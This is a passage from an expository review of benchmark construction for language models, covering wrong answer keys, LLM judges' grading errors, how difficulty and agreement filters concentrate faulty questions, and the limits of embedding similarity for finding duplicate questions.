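Bad answer keys are common elsewhere too. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval. In another study they cite, researchers collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as false labels, but 16.4% were right and had been marked wrong because of incomplete keys or failed equivalence checks.

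Keys written by models may be worse. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4's keys for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Current generators should do much better on the same questions, but developers now ask them to write much harder ones.

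### Judges that cannot solve the problem themselves

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a judge needs to be able to answer a question to grade it. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected keys. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% that got no clear verdict.

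Five of the models then served as judges, each grading with no key, with its own answer as the key, or with the human-written key. The researchers measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa when it had to pick the correct response from a pair.

| Questions | No key | GPT-4o's own answer as key | Human-written key |
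|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a correct key, GPT-4o was a poor judge of the questions it couldn't answer, and using its own answer seemed to make it worse. The human-written key restored most of the agreement. The other judges showed the same pattern, as did GPT-4o when it graded one response at a time. In that setting, the human-written key raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the questions it had failed. Questions that a judge fails tend to be harder in other ways too, but the key helped so much on the same questions that the main problem was probably the judge not knowing the answer.

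This result looks more encouraging than the Omni-MATH one, where Omni-Judge failed even with the key. The finance answers are probably easier to compare, because their keys contain full working and often end in a sum of money, while an Olympiad key may be a formula that the judge has to transform. A correct key makes grading easier only to the extent that comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem.

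The key also has to be right, because a wrong key can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' combined agreement with the human graders (kappa) was 0.69 when they were given human-written keys, 0.46 with no key, and 0.21 with keys that people had deliberately made wrong. When the key was GPT-4o's own answer, which the human graders had confirmed, kappa was 0.61, so a model can write the keys if someone verifies them.

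Judges that work without an answer key matter because pipelines use them to check the keys, as FLAME does when its verifier goes through the generator's solution. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Fifteen models acted as both solvers and judges. The judge saw the problem and a solver's full response, and the researchers used the key only to score the verdicts. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

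False rejections were concentrated in the hard problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study, the judge rejected 49.0% of the right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, even when not told to. They analysed GPT-4o's verdicts on hard problems and found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections.

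This method can be less accurate than tossing a coin. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every right answer. If solvers' wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it also accepts half of those, because they match its own choice. Its average accuracy over right and wrong answers is (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%, compared with 50% for a coin. Zhou and colleagues observed accuracy below 50% on hard logical reasoning problems.

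False acceptances depended more on which model wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak solver Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't simply due to the strong solver failing on harder problems. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic mistakes, while strong solvers more often miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which is harder to spot. Two judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger solvers, though the decline was less steep.

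These rates do not apply to a judge that has a correct key, since it doesn't need to solve the problem. They do suggest that using a judge to check keys is risky. A stronger generator's wrong solutions are likely to be more convincing, so a judge may miss most of its wrong keys.

### Should the judge follow a key that looks wrong?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Against the Reference* that a judge should follow the answer key even when it would have answered differently. To test whether judges do this, the researchers replaced the keys of factual questions with false ones and wrote answers that matched either the true key or the false one. They counted a verdict as correct only if it followed the key supplied.

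When the false key was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers matched the false key, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Across the 13 judges, accuracy dropped especially sharply on answers that matched the false key. Plausible false keys, which are more like real mistakes, reduced accuracy less, with GPT-4o falling from 99.1% to 77.1%.

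More forceful instructions to follow the key helped GPT-4o only partly. GPT-5's score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random false keys on SciQ, and by 1.3 points with plausible ones. These results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues' conclusion that greater capability does not remove the problem. Developers can probably get a judge that follows the key even when it is wrong.

It is less clear whether a judge should follow the answer key when the key is wrong. Lee and colleagues would count GPT-5 mini's verdict on the divisibility problem as correct, because it followed the key. Ballon and colleagues counted it as an error, because the answer it rejected was mathematically right. Following the key holds every solver to the same standard. It also makes errors easier to repair, since correcting one key and grading again fixes every verdict that depended on it. But a solver loses points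 for being right where the key is wrong, and this probably hurts the best solvers most.

A judge that overrules the key can avoid that problem. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges recognised some deliberately altered keys as wrong and graded the response correctly, but most of the judges' departures from those keys were reasoning errors. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, gives a more natural example. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key followed one reading of it. The solver answered a more obvious reading by explaining that the boy and girl have no names, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the key and accepted the answer. The researchers checked 30 verdicts by hand and counted this as the only error, though they found the solver's answer hard to fault.

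A judge can be confidently wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that answer the question themselves before grading. Answering first made them much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but when it was wrong, they graded against it and penalised correct responses.

Whether overruling the answer key helps therefore depends on how many keys are wrong and how often the judge overrules a right one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong and the judge corrects half of them, or 25. It does net harm if it also overrules more than 25 of the 950 right keys, or 2.6%. If 375 keys were wrong, roughly the rate in the MT-Bench sample, and the judge still corrected half of them, it could overrule 30% of the right keys before doing net harm.

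When someone has verified a benchmark's answer keys, the better default is for the judge to follow them. The choice is harder with unverified keys, especially on difficult problems, where the keys are probably least reliable and the judge is most likely to be wrong when it overrules them. A judge can also grade by the key and separately flag keys that may be wrong, which keeps the grading consistent and gives a person a list of keys to check.

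## How do judge errors change which questions survive?

Filtering questions by a judge's verdicts can concentrate the judge's mistakes in the benchmark. If most answers are right and the filter keeps only the questions whose answers the judge rejected, a 5% error rate on right answers can make misgraded questions nearly a quarter of the finished benchmark. The filter also concentrates questions with a wrong answer key, because even a perfect solver fails them.

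### A thousand questions and two filters

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong answer key. One solver attempts each question once. It correctly answers 90% of the 950 questions with correct keys, and its answer never matches a wrong key. The judge rejects 5% of the answers that match the key and accepts 2% of those that don't.

The solver is therefore right on 855 of the correctly keyed questions and wrong on 95, which are the truly hard ones. A difficulty filter that keeps every question whose answer the judge rejected will keep

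- 95 × 0.98 ≈ 93 truly hard questions
- 855 × 0.05 ≈ 43 questions that the solver answered correctly and the judge misgraded
- 50 × 0.98 = 49 questions with a wrong key

That makes 185 questions, half of which survived for some reason other than difficulty. Because some keys are wrong, a solver that made no mistakes would score only 73%, even if the judge matched its answers to the keys perfectly.

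An agreement filter keeps the other 815 questions. Only one of them has a wrong key, so the share of wrong keys falls from 5% to about 0.1%. But the filter keeps only 2 of the 95 truly hard questions, both because the judge accepted a wrong answer. This solver gets almost every question in the resulting benchmark right, so the benchmark can't show whether another model is better.

The mix of questions that a difficulty filter keeps depends most on how good the solver is. In the table, only the solver's accuracy on correctly keyed questions changes.

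| Solver's accuracy | Truly hard | Misgraded | Wrong key | Total kept | Share truly hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 372 | 29 | 49 | 450 | 83% |
| 80% | 186 | 38 | 49 | 273 | 68% |
| 90% | 93 | 43 | 49 | 185 | 50% |
| 95% | 47 | 45 | 49 | 141 | 33% |
| 99% | 9 | 47 | 49 | 105 | 9% |

As the solver improves, the number of misgraded and wrongly keyed questions stays roughly the same while the truly hard ones disappear. Developers usually want a difficulty filter in order to challenge the best models, but filtering with those models leaves the smallest share of truly hard questions. The other settings matter less. With the solver at 90%, halving the number of wrong keys raises that share from 50% to 58%, and halving the judge's rejections of matching answers raises it to 57%. Halving the judge's acceptances of non-matching answers changes almost nothing.

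Many pipelines require several failed attempts before a question counts as hard. If the judge's mistakes are random, this guards well against misgrading, because the chance of rejecting three matching answers in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. It doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, as Omni-Judge might with a formula it can't simplify. It also doesn't help with wrong answer keys, 47 of which would survive three attempts. Truly hard questions are more likely to drop out, since a solver that fails once may succeed on the second or third try.

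### Wrong keys among the questions that models fail

Image classification is a good test of this argument because a program compares the predicted class with the label, so there are no judge errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark that people have since relabelled. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The figure was 28% among the images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labelled images of a single object, which are what a difficulty filter is supposed to find.

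Guo expresses the effect as

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive the filter, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the 1,000-question example, θ = 0.05 × 0.98 / 0.185, or about 26%. For the strictest ImageNet filter, the published figures imply that about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

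The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small, easy images, fit the pattern in the table above. Only 0.8% of its labels are wrong, but the most accurate classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled image. The strictest filters Guo built from these classifiers kept 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled.

Difficult text benchmarks also contain many faulty questions. Guo lists Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, among the benchmarks whose questions models of the time had to fail. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 with help from models. The reviewers kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in grading. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the questions with a corrected problem or answer and by 10 points on the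 full text-only set. Together, these gains imply that about a quarter of the text-only set had a fault that could affect scores.

The corrected questions were easier than average. GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right, compared with 43% of the whole corrected set. The other six models with published results also did better on them, though Gemini 3 Pro did so by less than a percentage point. Selection would produce this result, because a fairly easy question with a wrong key can pass a filter that keeps only questions models fail. But there are other possible explanations. The full set still includes the 689 unsettled questions, some of which probably have wrong keys that lower models' scores. The reviewers also saw models' answers, which may have pulled the new keys towards the answers models tend to give.

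Grading errors can also be concentrated among the questions that models fail. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs and judges the fixes by running tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. For the related SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of their tests are too strict and others too lenient, so not all the errors make the benchmark look harder.

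*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, found a similar problem in its own results. An early version counted 5.5% of model–question pairs as reasoning failures, meaning that the model was wrong even with the relevant policy in front of it. In many of these cases, the model had given the right answer in different words. For example, exact matching rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key was "entire\_limb". After the developers gave questions of this kind a fixed list of options, a later version counted 2.4% as reasoning failures. That version also covered more models, and the list may have made the questions easier, so false rejections probably don't explain the whole drop.

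Hard benchmarks contain errors partly because of selection and partly because experts find it harder to write correct answer keys for hard questions. Many FrontierMath problems take a specialist hours or days to solve, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. *VeRA* (2026), a system that generates variants of competition mathematics problems, gives a more direct comparison. All 220 of the fresh variants that its experts audited passed, but only 1,733 (75%) of the 2,299 candidates deliberately made harder passed at first. Another 454 passed after repair. A difficulty filter may therefore start with a higher rate of wrong keys among the hard questions it is meant to keep.

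Elsewhere, most failures seem to be genuine. *KLEAR* (2026), which evaluates models in Korean, attributed only 342 of 5,808 incorrect responses (6%) to defective questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined three statistics exams and checked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It confirmed two wrong answer keys, both in the same high-school exam, and attributed the other low scores to difficulty, images, or references to other questions. The questions came from ordinary exams, not from a set filtered to keep those that models failed.

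### When solvers repeat the wrong key

The 1,000-question example assumes the solver's answer never matches a wrong key. Real solvers sometimes match one, which makes both filters less predictable.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, searched for faults in samples from 15 older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one leading model had failed. Difficulty filters select questions by nearly the same rule, but the researchers used it to find questions to correct or remove. In one problem, you had 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies and are asked how many bags of cookies you have, but the answer key gives 2. For most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from such faults.

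In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in three other benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues found more faulty questions than the number of errors reported for leading models. The models must therefore have matched the answer key on some faulty questions, which can easily happen when a question is ambiguous and the models read it the same way as its writer did. Vendrow and colleagues note that their search would miss a faulty question if every model agreed with the key, so their counts are lower bounds.

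Models can also make the same mistake. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) ran 16 model configurations three times each on textbook problems. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value. A pipeline that used the most common answer as the key would have recorded that value as correct, and an agreement filter would then have approved it.

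Suppose the solver in the example reproduces 20 of the 50 wrong keys. The agreement filter then keeps about 20 questions with wrong keys, or 2.4% of the benchmark, instead of one. The difficulty filter keeps 30 instead of 49, so its output improves slightly. An agreement filter therefore depends on the solver not repeating the generator's errors, and a solver from the same model family could make the filter much less useful.

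### What FLAME's audit can show

FLAME has no difficulty filter, but Islam and colleagues audited it in a way that imitates one. In each domain, an expert solved a random sample of questions and a second sample of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had failed. The questions are multiple choice, so the audit measures wrong keys and not misgrading. Islam and colleagues report these counts of wrong keys:

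| Domain | Random sample | Questions a strong model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate Finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal Finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

In Machine Learning, the rate appears to rise from 3% to 6.7% among the failed questions, but the 6.7% figure is based on a single question and has a 95% interval of 0.2% to 32%.

The audit would have been a weak test of selection even with larger samples, because the models failed so many questions. The best of the 12 models that Islam and colleagues tested got 28% of the Machine Learning questions wrong, so the group of questions that one of the two strong models failed must include at least 28% of them. If 3% of all keys are wrong and every one of those questions is in that group, at most 0.03 / 0.28, or about 11%, of the group's keys are wrong. A sample of 15 would then contain at most 1.6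 wrong keys on average, compared with 0.45 if there is no selection effect. Finding one is consistent with either. In Personal Finance, where the best model failed half of the questions, selection could at most double the rate of wrong keys.

In the audit, 86 of the 88 failed questions across the three domains had correct keys, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of wrong keys is about 8%. Wrong keys therefore probably explain only a small part of the models' failures on FLAME. This fits the top rows of the table, where the solver fails often and truly hard questions greatly outnumber faulty ones.

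Islam and colleagues say that FLAME has fewer wrong keys than GSM8K (5%) or MMLU (6.5%). The pooled random sample, with 3 wrong keys in 202, supports this, but the interval for Machine Learning alone reaches 8.5%, above both of those rates. The low counts may also miss some wrong keys, because the two models that flagged the failed questions also wrote and checked them. If Gemini made a mistake in a key and Claude overlooked it, both could easily repeat it as solvers, and the question would never enter the second sample.

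### Checking validity before difficulty

Some pipelines reduce the problem by checking that a question is valid before they measure how hard it is. BenchEvolver, for example, turns programming problems that models already solve into harder ones. It first changes the reference solution so that the old approach no longer works, then writes a problem statement and tests to match the new solution.

Wu and colleagues check each new competition problem by comparing the reference solution, a slow but simple program written from the statement alone, and a model that reads the statement and works out the outputs of the public examples. If the three disagree, the pipeline tries up to three times to repair the problem before rejecting it. If the problem passes, each model in a panel of target models tries it four times. The pipeline converts the pass rate into a difficulty level and accepts the problem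 only if it is at least one level harder than the original and no easier than the version it was developed from.

The check seems to help, but it doesn't remove every faulty problem. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the accepted competition problems and judged between 90% and 98% of them valid, depending on which model had written them. A simpler method that began with the problem statement reached 79%. The acceptance rule somewhat favors faulty problems, because the pipeline tries again when a valid problem is too easy but stops when an invalid one passes the check and the panel fails to solve it.

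Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a case where this pressure is much stronger, because they trained the generator to write problems that a solver fails. A generator with that goal alone can succeed by writing nonsense. Lai and colleagues therefore gave it a reward of

R = V × (1 − A)

where A is the solver's accuracy, and V is 1 if a verifier accepts the problem and its key and 0 if it doesn't. They tested this on indefinite integrals, where a program can check the key almost perfectly by differentiating it.

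At the start of training, only 31% of generated problems had a valid key, and the solver's pass rate on those was 36%. If the solver never matched an invalid key, 78% of its failures were on invalid problems. After 200 training steps, 76% of problems had a valid key, and the pass rate on them had fallen to 18%. Under the same assumption, invalid problems still accounted for 28% of failures, so the verifier was still necessary after the generator had learned from it.

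When no such program exists, developers can set a minimum pass rate. To build the LiveCodeBench-Plus benchmark, Wu and colleagues had people review the new problems and kept only those with a combined pass rate between 5% and 75% across eight models. Each model made four attempts, so a problem needed at least 2 successes in 32. Few problems with wrong tests are likely to reach this minimum, since a correct program usually fails such tests.

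A minimum pass rate works only if the judge seldom accepts non-matching answers. If the judge accepts 2% of non-matching answers at random, a question with a wrong key has a 13% chance of getting two or more acceptances in 32 attempts. At 10%, the chance rises to 84%, which makes the minimum almost useless.

The minimum also removes valid questions that no current model can solve. Lai and colleagues point out that R-Zero, an earlier method that takes the solvers' most common answer as the key, excludes problems when no solver's answer supports the key. Their own system checks the key separately, so it can keep valid problems that the solver failed in all ten attempts. These made up 4.6% of its candidates in the first round of training and 8.7% in the third. An agreement filter would have discarded them all, although they are the most useful questions for measuring future progress.

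People can recover some of these questions by checking the survivors by hand. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings agreed showed only the labelled class. Other models scored 22% on the full group and 44% on the verified images, so the verified images were still hard. ImageNet-A seems to have benefited in the same way. Its builders applied a difficulty filter and then picked clear images by hand. An annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet-A images that could be decided, about the same rate as in ImageNet.

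### Is a strict judge the safer choice?

A common argument for strict judges is that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. A pipeline can replace a discarded question for a few cents, while a bad question affects every model tested on it. Moussa and colleagues reason this way about D3-Gym, whose checking scripts reject about a third of correct solutions. They say that rejecting wrong solutions is what stops errors from reaching later users.

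The argument works only if the pipeline discards questions whose answers the judge rejects. A difficulty filter keeps those questions, so every false rejection adds a misgraded question to the benchmark. Suppose the judge in the 1,000-question example is a rule-based checker that never accepts a non-matching answer but rejects 14% of the matching ones, the average Huang and colleagues found in mathematics. The difficulty filter keeps 95 truly hard questions, 50 with wrong keys and 120 that the solver answered correctly but the judge rejected. These misgraded questions are the largest group.

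A lenient judge does surprisingly little harm to an agreement filter. If the judge accepted 20% of non-matching answers instead of 2%, the filter would keep 841 questions, including 19 of the 95 truly hard ones and 10 (1.2%) with wrong keys. Strictness matters more when the generator makes more mistakes. If there were 300 wrong keys instead of 50, the same judge would accept 60 of them, about 9% of the benchmark.

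Strict judges also reject some kinds of right answers more often than others. Moussa and colleagues found that their scripts' disagreements with the hand-written ones were concentrated among solutions that only narrowly met the hand-written criteria. When Zhou and colleagues tested judges without an answer key, the judges rejected about half of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and almost none of those to the easiest quarter. A pipeline that used such judges and started with equal numbers of correctly answered questions from the two groups would keep about two easy questions for every hard one.

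Judge errors can also change the mix of subjects. xVerify-8B-I accepted correct answers much less often in mathematics than in chemistry. At those rates, a benchmark that began with equal numbers of correctly answered questions in each subject would become 63% chemistry. Generating more questions wouldn't correct this, because the judge would reject the same proportions of the new ones. Developers would have to set a target for each subject and difficulty level and keep generating until they met it, which would take many more questions in categories where the judge often makes mistakes.

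## Does embedding similarity show that two questions test the same thing?

A similarity filter makes sense only if questions with close embeddings test the same thing. They often do, but two questions can also have a high cosine similarity because they share a topic, a setting or most of their wording, even though they need different methods. Questions that need the same method can also look quite different from each other.

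### What an embedding captures

Developers train embedding models on large collections of text so that texts that appear in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers. This works well for searching documents by topic. The usual benchmarks for these models mainly measure topical overlap, rephrasing and whether a passage contains an answer, as Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER-MATH*, a study of search in mathematics. A model can do well on all of these without being able to distinguish two exam problems that need different formulas.

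A simplified calculation shows how shared content can hide a difference. Suppose two embeddings of length 1 each consist of a common part and a distinctive part at right angles to it. If the common part makes up a share w of the squared length, then

cos(a, b) = w + (1 − w)c

where c is the cosine similarity of the two distinctive parts. With w = 0.9 and unrelated distinctive parts (c = 0), the similarity is 0.90, which is FLAME's threshold. With w = 0.95, it is still 0.90 when the distinctive parts point in opposite directions (c = −1). Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but questions from one textbook chapter have a lot in common, and the words that decide the answer may be a small part of the text.

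In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) compare two edits to a 44-word sentence about grants, which says that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" hardly affects the meaning, and the edited sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. Changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the negated sentence was closer to the original than the harmless rewording. This is only one sentence and one embedding model, SONAR, but it shows that an edit can greatly change a sentence's meaning while barely changing its embedding.

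### Two kinds of error

Two questions about ten tosses of a fair coin might ask for the chance of at least one head and the chance of exactly one head. Their wording is nearly identical, but the answers are 1,023/1,024 and 10/1,024. The first is quickest to solve by subtracting the chance of no heads from 1, while the second requires counting the positions where the single head can fall. Filtering out one of them as a duplicate would probably be a false removal.

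Two differently worded questions can test the same skill. Suppose one question is "If 12 guests at a party all shake hands with one another once, how many handshakes are there?" and another is "If a sheet of paper has 12 points, no three of them in a line, how many lines can you draw through two of the points?" Both answers are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66, and both questions test whether the solver can count pairs. They share few words, so a filter could easily miss the duplicate and keep both.

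Some pairs are duplicates under one definition but not under another. If the party in the handshake question has 30 guests, the answer changes to 435 but the method stays the same. FLAME's prompt defines such a question as a duplicate, but its similarity filter has no such rule. The filter also embeds the correct answer, which should move the two coin questions slightly further apart. It should do the same to the two handshake questions, even though the prompt defines them as duplicates.

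### Similar statements with different physics

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, ran a small test in which wording and meaning pull in different directions. They wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. One of them gives the work per cycle as

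W = Q_H (1 − T_C / T_H)

where Q_H is the heat the engine takes in, and T_C and T_H are the absolute temperatures of the cold and hot reservoirs. For each correct statement they wrote three flawed versions with nearly the same wording. One used degrees Celsius, another turned the temperature ratio upside down, and the third confused the work with the heat the engine gives off.

With reservoirs at 300 and 600 kelvin, the engine turns half of the heat into work. Putting the same temperatures into the formula in degrees Celsius, about 27 and 327, wrongly gives 92%.

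Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer embedded all 20 statements with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and plotted them so that similar ones attracted each other. The statements grouped mainly by wording, with each correct one next to its own flawed versions. If the embeddings reflected the physics, the five correct statements would be close together, or the five with the same error would.

The pattern was clearest after Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer subtracted the average embedding from each statement's embedding. This removes much of what all the statements have in common, and here it made the differences in wording stand out more. They compare the result to how physics novices tend to sort problems by surface features, while experts sort them by principle. The test is small, and they judged the groups from a plot, so it doesn't give an error rate.

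Their main study used 992 handwritten solutions to four problems from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. A language model transcribed the solutions in five styles, and the researchers embedded each version in nine ways. They checked whether pairs of solutions with similar embeddings had received similar scores. The best rank correlation was 0.198, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Three of the nine methods used a Jina model in a mode intended for tasks such as duplicate detection, but none of the three appeared in the ten best combinations of embedding and transcription style.

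The low correlation is weaker evidence than the Carnot test. Two students can get the same score for different mistakes, so even a perfect measure of what they wrote would not predict scores perfectly.

### Method and wording in mathematics solutions

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether common similarity measures can detect when two solutions use the same method. The study compares solutions to the same problem, not different questions, so it is only indirect evidence about duplicate filters. But questions generated from one chapter also share a lot of text, and a filter has to separate what they test from that shared wording.

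The researchers chose 20 mathematics problems and four pairs of correct, model-written solutions to each. Two people labelled each of the 80 pairs as using the same approach or different ones. Approaches counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. The two people agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even people don't always agree on what counts as the same method.

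Lee and colleagues compared these labels with cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) and with a simpler measure based on how many two-word sequences the solutions share. Both measures sometimes rated similar solutions as different and different solutions as similar. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra, while a third used another method with similar notation. Both measures put the two discriminant solutions further apart than the pair with different methods.

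One cause was that correct solutions to a problem tend to restate the same conditions, begin with the same steps and present the answer in the same format. On the median problem, the average word in a solution appeared in 61.2% of the correct solutions. Both measures were much worse at separating methods on problems with more word overlap than this.

The other cause was rewording. The researchers made small changes to solutions without changing the method, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. These changes alone pushed solutions with the same method further apart than the original solutions with different methods. Changing the overall presentation as well made little further difference. This is a concern for similarity filters because a generator can easily reword a question it has already written.

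### The concordance test

Lee and colleagues then ran a larger test, in which GPT-5.2 grouped correct solutions by method. For each problem, they repeatedly drew two sets of four solutions, with one set covering one more method than the other. A measure's concordance is the share of these comparisons in which the set with more methods gets the higher diversity score. For cosine distance, that score is the average distance over all pairs of solutions in the set. Guessing would give about 50%.

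Tier 1 compared a set that used one method with a set that used two. Tier 2 compared two methods with three, and tier 3 compared three with four. Cosine distance and the other existing measures did well in tier 1, but their concordance fell substantially in tiers 2 and 3. Replacing the embedding model with any of four others, two of them designed for code, didn't change this pattern.

The fall partly results from how the test works. Four solutions form six pairs, and an extra method changes how many of those pairs use different methods, as follows.

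| Tier | Methods in the two sets | Pairs with different methods, less varied set | Pairs with different methods, more varied set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 |

The average distance therefore has about a quarter as much signal in tiers 2 and 3 as in tier 1. A measure that puts a different-method pair further apart than a same-method pair 75% of the time would have a concordance of about 86% in tier 1 and 61% in tiers 2 and 3. This assumes that the six distances in a set are independent and that distances follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of pair. So a large fall in concordance shows only that a measure's signal is too weak to detect one more method in a set that is already varied. The measure may still respond to method.

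A simpler test by Lee and colleagues avoids this problem and is closer to what a duplicate filter does. It checks whether a measure puts two solutions that use different methods further apart than two that use the same method. Of the three measures tested, cosine distance was the worst for all three models that wrote the solutions, and the count of shared two-word sequences was the best for two of them. This is disappointing, because an embedding model uses far more computation than counting word sequences.

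Both tests depend on GPT-5.2's groups being right. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 68 of the 80 pairs, including 62 of the 64 on which the two annotators had agreed, but only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, whose labels the researchers decided. It is therefore reliable on clear cases, but people and judge models are both uncertain about fine distinctions between methods. The study's conclusions held when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.2.

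### Searching for the same mathematical idea

Some embedding models are much better at this than others. Georgiev and colleagues took 1,000 mathematics problems, mostly at high-school or olympiad level, and selected 150 possibly related problems for each. A language model compared the candidates in pairs and chose the one more relevant to the original, judging by their solutions as well as their wording. The researchers turned these choices into relevance ratings and tested how well 42 search systems put the most relevant problems in their top ten.

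The scores below are for systems that saw only the problem statements, which is the setting closest to comparing questions. A perfect ranking would score 1, and the worst system scored 0.406, so even a poor score can be well above zero.

| System | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B | embedding model trained on reasoning tasks | 0.685 |
| text-embedding-3-large | general-purpose embedding model | 0.540 |
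| text-embedding-3-small | general-purpose embedding model that FLAME uses | 0.497 |
| Jaccard | share of words in common | 0.448 |
| RoBERTa | older language model | 0.406 |

FLAME's embedding model scored only slightly better than counting shared words, and about a third of the way from the worst score to the best. Developers can therefore improve a filter by choosing a better embedding model. FLAME's questions also cover finance and machine learning, where the gap between the models may differ.

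Georgiev and colleagues also tested whether the models could find a true duplicate of each query, an equivalent problem in different words, among 71,000 documents. ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B ranked the duplicate first for 45% of queries, and its median rank was 2. For text-embedding-3-large, the duplicate came first for 9% of queries, and the median rank was 116.

A rank of 116 is within the top 0.2% of the collection, which is useful if something else will check the results but poor if the filter acts on similarity alone. In half of the cases, at least 115 other problems were scored at least as similar to the query as its duplicate was, so a threshold low enough to catch the duplicate would have flagged them too. FLAME's filter compares only about 25 candidates per chapter on average, which makes its task easier, but questions from the same chapter are probably more alike than most problems in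 a large collection.

### How many similar pairs are duplicates?

The most direct evidence comes from research on contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for differently worded equivalents of benchmark questions. They used MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming problems.

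The researchers used embeddings to find the 0.1% of training items most similar to each question. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether a sample of these pairs were duplicates. The share it judged to be duplicates was close to zero at the lowest similarities in the sample and rose steeply to between 60% and 85% at cosine similarities above 0.8. A pair above 0.8 was therefore probably, but not certainly, a duplicate. The true share of duplicates may be somewhat higher, because the judge missed some kinds of duplicate when the researchers checked it against 190 hand-labelled pairs.

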